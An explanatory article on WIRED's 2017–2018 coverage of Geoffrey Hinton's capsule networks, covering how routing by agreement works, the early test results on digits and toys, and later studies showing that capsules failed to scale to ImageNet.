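# Tom Simonite's reporting on Geoffrey Hinton, capsule networks and brain-inspired AI

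## The 2017 article and the neural networks it questioned

Tom Simonite is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for WIRED. Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most of present-day AI. Simonite wrote two WIRED pieces about Hinton, who was then working at Google. The first, in November 2017, described capsule networks, which Hinton hoped would change how computers recognise objects in images. The second, a 2018 interview, covered Hinton's view that computers should think more like brains. In both, Hinton found fault with the industry's most successful technique, which the industry credited to him.

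Adweek reported that WIRED had hired Simonite as a senior writer on AI from 5 June 2017, and he was five months into the job when the first piece came out. He came from MIT Technology Review, where he had been San Francisco bureau chief (Roush, 2022, *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*). He later edited business stories at WIRED, and the Washington Post hired him in 2024 (Roush, 2024, *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*).

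Hinton was 69, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute, a new AI research centre in the city. He also worked half time for Google from 2013 to 2023, as he told an interviewer for the University of Edinburgh. He had not yet won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, or the Nobel Prize in Physics.

### A cat from a new angle

A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of the connections from examples. It could learn to decide whether a photograph shows a cat. James Somers's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) works through a similar case with hot dogs. A black-and-white picture 100 pixels wide and 100 tall enters the network as 10,000 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. These numbers set the activity of the units in the bottom layer, which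 connect to a layer of a few thousand more. Further layers lead up to two units at the top, one for "cat" and one for "not a cat". Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many such layers.

Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on its connection and adds up the results. For example, activities of 0.5 and 0.2 with weights of 2 and −1 give a total of 0.8. A simple function then turns the total into the unit's own activity.

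The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. Backpropagation, the standard learning method, corrects the weights by passing errors backward through the layers. It first compares the activity of the two top units with the values the photograph's label calls for. It then works out how much each connection into those units contributed to the error, and repeats this for each layer down to the bottom. If E is the error and w is one weight, the method computes the slope ∂E/∂w and replaces w with w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. After training on many labelled pictures, the lower layers respond to edges and the higher ones to shapes and parts, although no one programmed the network to detect these features.

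Image networks usually add two more techniques. A convolutional network applies the same learned feature detectors at every position, so an ear detector learned from cats on the left of the frame also works on the right. Max-pooling keeps only the strongest response in a small area and discards its exact position. If an ear detector gives 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0 at four neighbouring spots, the next layer receives only the 0.9. This makes the network tolerant of small shifts, but it also loses some of the information about how ears, eyes and nose lie relative to one another.

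Hinton had been complaining about this for years. In a 2014 Reddit Q&A, he called pooling "a big mistake" and said the fact that it worked so well was a disaster. KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014) records the remark, and a companion piece, *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014), connects the objection to the loss of spatial information.

Convolution can handle a cat that has moved across the picture, but it has no comparable provision for one that has rotated or is seen from above. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), one of the two papers behind Simonite's article, describes two ways to deal with such changes. Engineers can copy the feature detectors for every orientation and stretch as well as every position, or they can collect more labelled pictures to cover the variations, which was the usual choice in practice. The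 number of detectors or pictures needed grows exponentially with the number of ways the image can change. A flat shape can rotate, stretch in two directions and slant, and ten settings for each of these four changes make 10,000 combinations. A real cat varies even more, because turning it hides some parts and reveals others.

### The 2012 result

People paid attention to Hinton in 2017 because he had been right once before, against the prevailing opinion. In 1986, he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper showing that backpropagation could train neural networks with several layers. Most AI researchers at the time regarded neural networks as a dead end. According to MIT Technology Review, it took another 26 years for computers to become powerful enough to make good use of the discovery.

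The proof came in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network now called AlexNet. It had 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers, according to Gary Marcus's critical survey of the field, *Deep Learning* (2018). Its error was 16.4%, and a version with extra training data reached 15.3%, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Deep Image* (2015) lists the runner-up at 26.2% and the third team at 27.0%. The winner of the first contest, in 2010, had 28.2%. The best conventional entry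 in 2012 improved on that by two percentage points, and AlexNet by almost twelve.

Hinton later told the University of Edinburgh interviewer that his students had developed the network "with my help" and that this was how "the dam broke". Google hired all three within months, and other laboratories switched to the same methods.

The contest was nearly over by the time of Simonite's article. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error for 2017 as 2.25%, against about 5% for a trained person, after which the organisers retired the classification track. Hinton was therefore criticising a successful technology. He objected to how many pictures the networks needed to reach that accuracy, and to how they handled views the pictures had not covered.

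### What Simonite reported

The University of Toronto listed the article on 2 November 2017 under the title *Google's Artificial-Intelligence wizard unveils a new twist on neural networks*. This account of it relies on other publications' reports.

Simonite began with the example of a cat. In a passage that Big Think reproduces, he wrote that teaching a computer to recognise a cat from many angles could take thousands of photographs, whereas children learn to recognise a pet without such explicit training. Kaufman (2017), in *Google's Geoff Hinton Tests Capsule Networks as AI Solution*, a summary for the technology newsletter ETCentric, makes the child a toddler. The figure of thousands was more an illustration than a measurement. The University of Toronto's own write-up referred to millions of images, and Somers to 40 million pictures of hot dogs. The comparison with a child is also loose,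 because a child who lives with a cat sees it from thousands of angles, though without labels. Still, the networks of 2017 did need people to supply a large and varied set of labelled examples.

Hinton's proposed remedy was the capsule, a group of units whose joint output indicates whether a thing is present and describes its properties, such as where it is and which way it faces. A network that tracks the relative positions of a cat's nose and ears might then recognise the same cat from an unfamiliar angle. According to ETCentric, Simonite traced the idea that vision systems need a built-in sense of geometry to 1979, and a preliminary design for capsules to 2011. Big Think's date of the late 1990s looks like a slip, since Reuters also reported 1979 and Sabour and colleagues cite 1981 papers by Hinton on closely related ideas.

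Simonite reported that capsule networks had started to work. Hinton told him, "We've finally got something that works well," a remark quoted in Futurism's *We've Finally Created an AI Network That's Been Decades in the Making*. Only five weeks earlier, MIT Technology Review had published Somers's judgment that capsules had not worked so far, along with Hinton's reply that this was "just a temporary annoyance". Two papers had since appeared. Simonite reported that capsule networks matched the best earlier methods at recognising handwritten digits and almost halved the best previous error rate on a test with toys photographed from different angles.

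Simonite also reported the weaknesses. ETCentric and Futurism both repeat Hinton's admission to WIRED that the capsule networks ran more slowly than existing image-recognition software and that nobody had yet proved them on large image collections. Hinton was optimistic that he could fix both problems.

Futurism also quoted Hinton as saying, "I think the way we're doing computer vision is just wrong." This was a narrower criticism than one he had made that September. Asked about backpropagation, he had told the news site Axios that his view was to "throw it all away and start again", as WPI, an American university, reported. Capsule networks changed how the units were grouped and how information passed between layers, but Sabour and colleagues still trained theirs with a standard optimiser that depends on backpropagation.

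### What the outside experts vouched for

Simonite quoted three researchers from outside the project, none of whom claimed to have tested a capsule network. Kyunghyun Cho, who worked on image recognition at New York University, told him that everyone had been "looking for the next great leap from Geoff", as quoted by ETCentric. His remark shows how eagerly the field was waiting, but it is not evidence that the papers were good.

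Roland Memisevic, a University of Montreal professor and co-founder of the company Twenty Billion Neurons, thought the basic design of capsule networks should be able to extract more understanding than existing systems from the same amount of data. Science News' *New setup for image recognition AI lets a program think on its feet* explains his reasons more clearly. A network that has studied portraits may conclude that a face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, and then fail to recognize a profile with one eye showing. Engineers can get around this by training the network on millions of photographs from all angles, which Memisevic called "a disaster" for efficiency. He agreed that existing networks had this problem and considered capsules a plausible solution.

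Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist and a persistent critic of deep learning, was the most guarded. He told WIRED it was "too early to tell how far this particular architecture will go", but welcomed Hinton's departure from what he called a rut. The University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI* presents his comments as an example of researchers "lauding" the work, which overstates his praise.

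Two months later, Marcus argued in his survey that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and he cited Hinton's capsule paper as a sign that leading figures were beginning to imply as much. He presented its passage on exponential inefficiency as a worry about reliance on labelled examples, which is a fair reading of half of it. The passage is about coping with new viewpoints, and adding labelled data is one of the two inefficient ways to do that.

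### Reuters, the New York Times and the university

On Thursday 2 November Hinton spoke about the work at Go North, a Google technology conference in Toronto. Reuters' report on the talk survives as CGTN's *Google's Hinton outlines new AI advance that requires less data*. The headline is stronger than the evidence. Hugo Larochelle, who ran Google Brain's research in Montreal, said only that "the hope is that maybe we might require less data". The digit paper could not show whether capsule networks need less data, because Sabour and colleagues trained on the full standard set of 60,000 images and never measured how few would be enough. Reuters also reported that early testing had produced half the errors of current techniques, but did not mention that this was true for images of toys and not for digits.

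Hinton was more careful on stage than much of the writing about him. Reuters quoted him as saying "This is just a theory" and reported that he asked for tests on larger datasets. The University of Toronto quoted his bluntest caveat: "But until it works on large datasets, you shouldn't believe it." To its credit, the university printed this in an article celebrating its own professor, and kept it when its fundraising site reused the material.

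The New York Times followed at the end of the month with Cade Metz's profile of Hinton, which opens by crediting him with having changed how machines see in 2012. *A new way for machines to see, in Toronto* describes Hinton's work with Sara Sabour, the young Google researcher who was turning the idea into mathematics. In the text syndicated by Business Standard, Hinton hands Metz two white blocks and asks him to fit them into a pyramid. Metz doesn't manage it, nor did two MIT professors, one of whom declined to try. Hinton explains that people picture a whole object in three-dimensional space, and that the cut through the pyramid prevents them from doing so.

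The puzzle demonstrates something about human vision well, but it doesn't show whether capsule networks share the ability. Metz still draws a strong contrast, saying that an ordinary network sees in two dimensions and a capsule network can see in three. He is more exact about the published results, writing that the method recognises objects from unfamiliar angles more accurately "in certain situations".

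Hinton also told Metz that history was going to repeat itself, then added "I think", according to the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017). Reuters reports that he had been more specific with the Go North audience, likening capsules to his students' 2009 speech-recognition work, which was in the Android operating system by 2012. The paper makes a less flattering comparison, to speech research on recurrent networks (a type designed for sequences) at the start of the century. Sabour and colleagues expected that capsules would need "a lot more small insights" before they could beat a highly developed technology. Readers of the Reuters report might have expected products in about three years, but the paper gave little reason to expect them that soon.

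The results did matter to the coverage, since Hinton had been talking about capsules for years and the articles came when he had numbers to show. But the numbers came from small tests, and Reuters, Science News and the university all left out a weaker result from the same paper. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, capsules did about as well as convolutional networks had when researchers first tried them there. The paper's conclusion that capsules were "a direction worth exploring" seems about right on that evidence, which would not normally earn a researcher a WIRED feature, a Reuters report and a New York Times profile within a month.

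The rest of the confidence in capsules came from Hinton's reputation, and some of his admirers said so openly. On 29 November Ontario's research minister, Reza Moridi, told the provincial legislature that the Vector Institute existed "because of our faith in Dr. Hinton". This faith had a basis, because governments had funded Hinton's neural networks when most people thought them crazy, and the networks had succeeded in 2012. That was a reason to give capsules time and money, but it was weak evidence that they would work. It rested on one earlier success, and neither the journalists nor the minister had counted the unpopular ideas that stayed unpopular for good reason.

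## How capsule networks work and what the first tests showed

The basic idea behind the 2017 design goes back to a preliminary version in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011), in which Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang argued that convolutional networks were "misguided in what they are trying to achieve". Pooling discards the exact positions of a nose and a mouth, which a network needs to tell one face from another. Their capsules therefore also output each part's pose, meaning its position, size and orientation relative to the viewer.

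A network can use poses to check whether parts belong together. Suppose the centre of a face lies four centimetres above the mouth and one centimetre above the tip of the nose. A detected mouth then gives one estimate of the face's position and orientation, and a detected nose gives another. If the two estimates match, the parts probably form a face. When the head tilts, the poses of the mouth, nose and face all change, but the centre of the face is still four centimetres from the mouth in the mouth's own upward direction. The network can therefore store that relation once, in its weights, and use it for every angle. If the matrix T describes the mouth's pose and R the fixed relation between mouth and face, the predicted pose of the face is the product TR.

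The 2011 network received an image and an instruction such as "two pixels to the right", and had to draw the shifted image. In the simplest version, each of 30 capsules computed a horizontal position, a vertical position and a probability. The network added the shift to the positions and redrew the picture from the result. This worked only if the capsules' positions moved with the image, and they did. Other versions handled rotation, stretching and computer-generated cars seen from different viewpoints. But someone had to specify how each image had changed, and recognising objects by assembling parts into wholes remained a proposal.

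### Routing by agreement, step by step

Sabour and colleagues supplied the missing assembly step in 2017. Their network recognizes handwritten digits using three layers. An ordinary convolutional layer detects local features, and a second layer turns these into 1,152 small capsules, 32 types at each point of a 6 × 6 grid. The top layer has ten capsules, one for each digit. The second layer has to find the parts in the pixels. In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) later identified this step as the design's bottleneck.

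Each capsule outputs a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The small capsules output eight numbers each and the digit capsules sixteen. The arrow's length, always below 1, stands for the probability that the part or digit is present, and its direction stands for properties such as slant or thickness. For every image, the network then works out which parts belong to which digit. Writing i for a part and j for a possible whole, it goes through these steps:

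1. Each part predicts the output of each whole. It multiplies its own vector u by a learned matrix of weights W: ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ.
2. Each part divides its output among the wholes. The shares, called coupling coefficients, add up to 1 and come from scores b that start at zero. The softmax function turns scores into shares: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ), where the sum runs over all the wholes.
3. Each whole adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by the shares: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ.
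4. A "squashing" function shortens the total without turning it: vⱼ = [‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)] × [sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖], where ‖s‖ is the length of s. A length of 3 becomes 0.9, a length of 1 becomes 0.5, and a length of one third becomes 0.1.
5. The network compares each prediction with the whole's actual output and adds the result to the score: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ·vⱼ. The dot is the scalar product, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up. It is positive when two arrows point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones.

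The network then returns to step 2 with the new scores. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds.

A small case shows the effect. Two parts both predict (1,0) for whole A. For whole B, one part predicts (1,0) and the other (−1,0). With equal shares, A's total is 0.5 × (1,0) + 0.5 × (1,0) = (1,0), which squashes to (0.5,0). B's two predictions cancel to nothing. The scalar product of (1,0) and (0.5,0) is 0.5, so each part's score for A rises to 0.5 while its score for B stays at zero. The softmax turns those scores into a share of 1.65 / 2.65, or 0.62, for A. Two more rounds give these values:

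| Round | Each part's share to A | Each part's share to B | Length of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |

The individual predictions for B are as strong as those for A, but they conflict with each other, so B ends up with nothing. Max-pooling passes on the strongest response regardless of whether the responses agree. The first round of routing already separates A from B, because opposite predictions cancel in any sum. Later rounds move each part's output toward the whole it fits, which should matter most when several objects compete for the same parts.

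The network recalculates the shares for each image, while it learns the matrices W by backpropagation. Training penalises the network when the correct digit's capsule has a length under 0.9 or any other digit's capsule has a length over 0.1. It also requires three further layers to redraw the input image from the sixteen numbers of the correct digit's capsule. When Sabour and colleagues changed one of these numbers at a time and had the network redraw the digit, its width, slant or stroke thickness changed, or in one case the length of the tail of a 2. So the vectors represented recognisable properties, although nobody had specified which ones the network should represent.

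### Clean, overlapping and distorted digits

The main test used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The capsule network misclassified 25 of the 10,000 test images (0.25%), and a convolutional network built for comparison misclassified 39 (0.39%). The capsule network also had fewer adjustable parameters, 8.2 million compared with 35.4 million.

Much of that small gain came from the redrawing exercise, which the convolutional network did not have. Without it, the capsule network's error was 0.35% with three rounds of routing and 0.34% with one. With only one round, the shares stay equal, so routing by agreement made no measurable difference here without the redrawing exercise. MNIST also left little room for improvement. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, had already reached 0.35% with a convolutional network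 and considered the dataset almost solved. NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the capsule paper, put reviewers' reports online, and one reviewer called MNIST "a very limited metric".

Overlapping digits were a better test of the routing. Sabour and colleagues laid one MNIST digit over a different one, with the boxes around them overlapping by 80% on average, and the network had to identify both. Its error was 5.2%, against 8.1% for a convolutional network with about twice as many adjustable numbers. With equal shares instead of routing, the capsule network's error was 7.5%, so routing accounted for most of the improvement. In the redrawn images, the network separated the two digits and assigned a pixel to both where their strokes crossed. Another of the NIPS reviewers called these results "impressive", and they are the best evidence in the paper that routing does what its designers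 intended. But the task suited the design. Every image held exactly two digits on an empty background, and the two were never the same digit, which a network with one capsule per digit could not have represented twice.

Sabour and colleagues also tested Hinton's central claim, that capsules cope better with views that were not in their training data. They trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on digits that had been moved about the frame but not artificially rotated or stretched. They stopped the capsule network's training early so that both networks read about 99.2% of ordinary digits correctly. On affNIST, a set of digits with small random distortions, the capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%. The comparison is fair, because the networks were similar in size and equally accurate on ordinary digits, and the 13-point difference is large. Even so,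 the capsule network's accuracy fell by 20 points on distortions its makers described as small. Sabour and colleagues write that the network's stored relations between part and whole automatically generalise to novel viewpoints, but on this evidence they did so only in part.

Photographs were much harder. On CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks working together had an error rate of 10.6%. (The version the reviewers saw had 15.7%.) About two months before the capsule paper, *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) had reported 2.56%, about a quarter as many mistakes. In the same paper, a single, fairly ordinary convolutional network with 18 layers had an error rate of 4.7%.

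Sabour and colleagues blamed the backgrounds. Capsules do better when they can account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model. Adding a "none of the above" option for parts of the background helped but did not close the gap. The explanation is plausible and fits the good results on digits, which have plain black backgrounds, but the researchers did not test it, for example by removing the backgrounds from CIFAR-10. They also did not check whether the advantage on distorted digits held for CIFAR-10, although a reviewer had suggested this and said it would change their vote.

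### Matrix capsules

The result with toys came from the second paper, *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018), which kept the idea of routing by agreement but replaced most of the earlier design. The 2017 network had a 2.7% error rate on the same toys, slightly worse than the record at the time.

In the new design, a separate unit gives the probability that a part is present. A vector's length no longer has to represent this, so the squashing function is gone. The pose becomes a 4 × 4 matrix M of sixteen numbers. A part's vote for the pose of a whole is its matrix multiplied by a learned one, V = MW. W needs only sixteen weights, whereas turning one list of sixteen numbers into another would normally take 16 × 16 = 256. However, nothing forces M to hold a true position and orientation, and the paper says only that M "could learn to" represent them.

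The new routing finds clusters among the votes using a standard statistical method called expectation-maximisation (the "EM" of the title). The network starts by assigning each part equally to every whole. It then calculates the average and spread of the votes for each whole, weighting each vote by its part's current share in that whole. Next, it reassigns the parts, giving larger shares to wholes that seem to be present and whose average vote is close to the part's own. After three rounds, the average vote becomes the whole's pose.

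The network uses the spread of the votes to calculate the probability that the whole is present. For each of the sixteen entries in the matrix, it computes a cost, (βᵤ + log σ) × r, where σ is the spread of the votes, r is the total share of parts assigned to the whole, and βᵤ is a learned number. The probability is logistic(λ(βₐ − total cost)), where βₐ is also learned and λ rises on a fixed schedule. The logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Votes that lie close together have a small σ, so the cost is low and the probability is high.

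Hinton and his co-authors preferred this measure because the older one, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, barely differs between a good match and an excellent one. The cosine is 0.985 for arrows ten degrees apart and 0.9998 for arrows one degree apart, whereas a tenfold fall in the spread lowers log σ by 2.3 for every entry.

### Toys from new angles

The test images came from smallNORB, a dataset of photographs of 50 toys in five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars (Huang and LeCun, 2005, *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*). Two cameras photographed each toy from 18 directions and nine heights under six kinds of lighting. Half the toys were for training and half for testing, which gave 24,300 pairs of images in each set.

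The capsule network's error was 1.4%, against a previous best of 2.56%. That is a reduction of 45%, which supports the phrase "almost halved" that ETCentric took from Simonite's article. The figure was public within two weeks of the article, since Adrian Colyer's blog post on the paper, *Matrix capsules with EM routing* (2017), gives it. It depends on averaging the network's answers over several crops of each image. With one central crop the error was 1.8%, a reduction of 30%, which is the figure in the abstract on Google's site, Hinton and Frosst (2018), *Matrix capsules with EM routing*.

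The record was nearly seven years old. It belonged to Cireşan and colleagues, whose paper gives an error rate of 2.53%, averaged over 100 training runs that ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%. Their best run did slightly better than the capsule network with a single crop, but they had fed their network extra, specially filtered copies of each image, which the capsule network did without. The capsule network's small size is perhaps more impressive than its record. It had only 310,000 adjustable numbers, about a ninth as many as Cireşan's network by the capsule team's estimate, and a smaller version with 68,000 reached 2.2%.

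Routing mattered much more here than it had on MNIST. The error was 9.7% with one round of routing, 1.8% with three and 3.9% with five. The results were also sensitive to other choices. When the team trained the network with cross-entropy, a very common way of scoring errors, its error was 5.8%, worse than the 5.2% of the convolutional network they had built for comparison. Outsiders had difficulty reproducing the results, partly because the team released no code. In *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"*, Gritzman (2019) reached 95.4% accuracy with the small version, which is about twice as many errors as the original paper's 97.8% implies.

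The experiment most relevant to Hinton's argument tested the networks on unfamiliar viewpoints. The team trained both networks on toys seen from six neighbouring directions and tested them on the other twelve. They stopped training the capsule network when it matched the convolutional one on familiar directions, at 3.7% error. On the new directions, the capsule network's error was 13.5% and the convolutional network's was 20%. A second experiment used the three lowest camera heights for training and the six higher ones for testing. Both networks had 4.3% error on familiar heights. On the new heights, the capsule network's error was 12.3% and the convolutional network's was 17.8%.

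In both cases the capsule network made about 30% fewer mistakes than the convolutional network, which supports the claim that it handles new viewpoints better. Its error still roughly tripled when the viewpoint changed, so it fell far short of the child who knows the family cat from any side. The convolutional network was also a fairly weak baseline. Although the team had searched extensively for good settings, it made twice as many errors on the full test as the 2011 record holder, and the team did not report how a stronger one would perform on new viewpoints.

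Hinton and colleagues also reported that their capsule network was harder to fool than a convolutional network when an attacker made tiny, deliberate changes to an image and calculated those changes from the network under attack. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than a convolutional network when the attacker calculated the changes from a different, convolutional network.

It is doubtful how far these results carry over to ordinary photographs. The 24,300 test pairs show only 25 different toys, all painted the same matte green and photographed in greyscale from 30 to 70 degrees above the horizontal. Hinton's team chose the dataset because it isolates shape from colour and context. That is a sensible way to develop a method, but it leaves out most of what makes real scenes difficult. On NORB, a version with backgrounds and shifted toys, the capsule network's error was 2.6% and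 the best earlier result was 2.7%, so its large advantage had almost disappeared. A slightly larger capsule network had an error of 11.9% on CIFAR-10. The paper ended with a plan to build a more efficient version and try much larger networks on ImageNet.

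## What happened when researchers tried to scale capsule networks

Researchers outside Hinton's team eventually tested capsule networks on ImageNet, where they did badly. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues give the best result as 60.07% accuracy, from a 2019 system by Ahmed and Torresani. The leading convolutional network and the leading transformer (the design behind today's language models) both scored about 90%. These figures count only a program's first guess, so they are not comparable with the top-5 errors of 2012. The rivals had two or three more years of development, which can explain only a little of the 30-point gap. Nobody had shown the original 2017 network working on ImageNet.

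*Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks*, a December 2017 paper by the Princeton researchers Nair, Doshi and Keselj, reported 99.5% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 68.5% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On distorted digits, their capsule network scored 43% and a version of AlexNet scored 55%, the reverse of what Hinton's team had found. These results are weak evidence because the public code they had built on turned out to deviate from the original design. Later researchers ran more careful tests and asked whether routing by agreement contributed anything.

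### Routing compared with no routing

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, tested the two original routing methods and three successors, which they called OptimCaps, GroupCaps and AttnCaps. They kept each network's architecture and replaced only the routing. In one control, every part sent equal shares to all the wholes. In another, they drew the connection strengths at random between 0.8 and 1.2 at every step. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three training runs.

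| Routing method | Equal strengths | Random strengths | 3 rounds of routing | 10 rounds of routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2017) | 90.9% | 91.1% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| Matrix capsules (2018) | 93.0% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| OptimCaps | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| GroupCaps | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| AttnCaps | 93.2% | 93.1% | 70.3% | 42.6% |

Only GroupCaps did better with routing than without it, and by less than the variation between runs. On smallNORB's photographs of toys, most differences were also within that variation. Routing didn't help with unfamiliar rotations either. After training on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, the original method correctly identified 59.1% of digits rotated by any angle, compared with 61.7% for equal strengths.

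Paik and colleagues ran two further tests whose results are harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained networks with routing, then switched to equal or random routing strengths for testing, and accuracy hardly changed. They also split up the capsules and regrouped their units arbitrarily, which did not hurt performance. If the units of a capsule jointly described one object, regrouping them should have affected performance.

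These results conflict with those of Hinton's team, for whom extra rounds of routing had sharply reduced the error on the same toys. The difference probably comes from the rest of the network. Paik and colleagues put their capsules on top of a 34-layer convolutional network, which had already done most of the recognition. For three of the five methods, including the original, they also averaged the convolutional network's output over all positions first, which discarded much of the information that routing is supposed to use. They also tried a two-layer front end and stacks of up to five capsule layers, but neither improved the results. Their experiments show that routing does not improve networks in general, but they do not rule out that it helped in Hinton's much smaller network.

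They also found a fault in the method itself. Each round multiplies a part's share in a whole by the exponential of their agreement, a, and rescales the shares to add up to 1:

cᵢⱼ(new) = cᵢⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ cᵢₖ exp(aᵢₖ)

When a whole has a slightly larger share of a part, its output moves toward that part's prediction, which raises the agreement and enlarges the share again. In the earlier example with two parts, whole A's share was 0.75 in the third round and would reach 0.93 in the fifth and more than 0.99 in the tenth. This is harmless when the parts do belong to A, but the same feedback turns a doubtful preference into near-certainty. Paik and colleagues called this polarization.

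In *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, Ye, Li and Shen (2025) identified the quantity that the original routing method minimises, which Hinton's team had doubted existed, and proved that the method converges. The quantity is −Σⱼ(‖sⱼ‖ − arctan‖sⱼ‖), where sⱼ is the total that whole j receives. Because it is a concave function of the shares, it is lowest at a corner of the permitted region, where each part sends everything to just one whole. Polarization therefore follows from the method's own goal, and running the method for longer only brings it closer to that goal.

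### Fixed routes and dead capsules

Mitterreiter and colleagues tested whether routing works as intended. If it does, a part's output should go to different wholes in different images, because a curved stroke may belong to a 3 in one picture and an 8 in another. They trained 121 architectures of various sizes and measured how much the shares of output each capsule sent to different wholes varied from image to image.

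They compared real capsules with an ideal capsule that sends its whole output to one target at a time and uses all n targets equally often. The share it sends to any one target is 1 for 1/n of the images and 0 for the rest, so the standard deviation of that share is √[(1/n)(1 − 1/n)], or 0.24 for 16 targets. Dividing a real capsule's standard deviation by the ideal one gives 1 for ideal routing and 0 for a route that never changes. Multiplying that ratio by the number of targets gives a rough count of how many the capsule actually chooses among.

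They reported one design in detail, with four layers of 16 capsules, an output layer of ten, and routing between each layer and the next. They trained ten copies on digits and tested them on distorted ones:

| Capsule layer | Working capsules | Variation in routing (ideal = 1) | Effective number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
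| 4 | 5.9 | 0.38 | 3.8 |

In the two middle layers, an active capsule had fewer than two effective targets, so its route was nearly fixed. Routing varied even less on CIFAR-10. The counts in the middle layers were also low because fewer targets were still working. The third layer had far fewer working targets than the first, although its routing varied about as much relative to the ideal.

By the fourth layer, only about 6 of the 16 capsules still worked. The rest were dead, meaning that their output stayed close to zero for every image. In other designs, up to 84% of a layer's capsules were dead. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced this to backpropagation, which corrects a capsule's weights in proportion to its activity, and its activity in proportion to its weights. When both are close to zero, neither can grow, and the researchers never saw a dead capsule recover. The output layer avoids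 this problem because training pushes its capsules directly toward the right answer. Adding layers, the usual way to make a network more powerful, therefore adds many capsules that do nothing.

In the first layer, by contrast, all 16 capsules were active for every image, so none signalled a part that some digits have and others lack. Capsule activity also changed when the researchers rotated or stretched a digit, although the probability that a part is present should not depend on the angle. As in the tests by Paik and colleagues, networks with equal shares classified more accurately than those with routing.

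This is the strongest evidence against the 2017 design because it explains why the design failed as well as showing that it did. Mitterreiter and colleagues did not test matrix capsules, which use a different routing method, so the evidence applies less directly to them. They also changed the original design in ways that may have affected the results. They used ten rounds of routing, and their networks learned the starting scores instead of setting them to zero, which may have made it easier for the networks to settle into fixed routes.

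### The hardware defence

Capsules might have failed because nobody could run them at a useful size. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), the Google researchers Barham and Isard argued that chips and software had become so specialised for established methods that they were holding back new ones, and used capsules as their main example. *Learning with Capsules*, a 2022 survey by De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, reports that Barham and Isard's capsule network needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the parameters of their convolutional network. It still ran significantly slower in both main programming frameworks and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

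Adrian Colyer explains why in his summary of the paper, *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019). Ordinary processors handle capsules reasonably well, but nearly all AI research runs on accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of similar calculations at once. Engineers hand-tune a small set of standard operations for these chips, and the capsule calculation is not among them. The fastest workaround was to build it out of standard operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) partly fixed this problem with purpose-written code that made the calculation about four times faster.

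The defence explains why the experiments stayed small and why researchers with a choice of methods used others, but it does not explain the results of those experiments. Paik's and Mitterreiter's teams had no trouble running their networks, and the networks performed better with routing switched off.

The method itself also accounts for some of the memory and computation that capsule networks need. The 2017 design learns a separate matrix for every pair of part and whole. Two layers of 1,000 capsules, each with 16 numbers, therefore need 1,000 × 1,000 × 16 × 16, or 256 million weights. Attention, the corresponding step in a transformer, shares its matrices among all the units and needs only a few hundred weights for vectors of that length. By the formulas that Mitterreiter and colleagues give, it also takes about a sixteenth of the arithmetic. Attention avoids dead units too, because it divides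 a fixed total weight among each receiving unit's inputs, so every unit receives something. In a capsule network, each part divides its output among the wholes, and some wholes may receive almost nothing.

### Misleading images, small networks and small datasets

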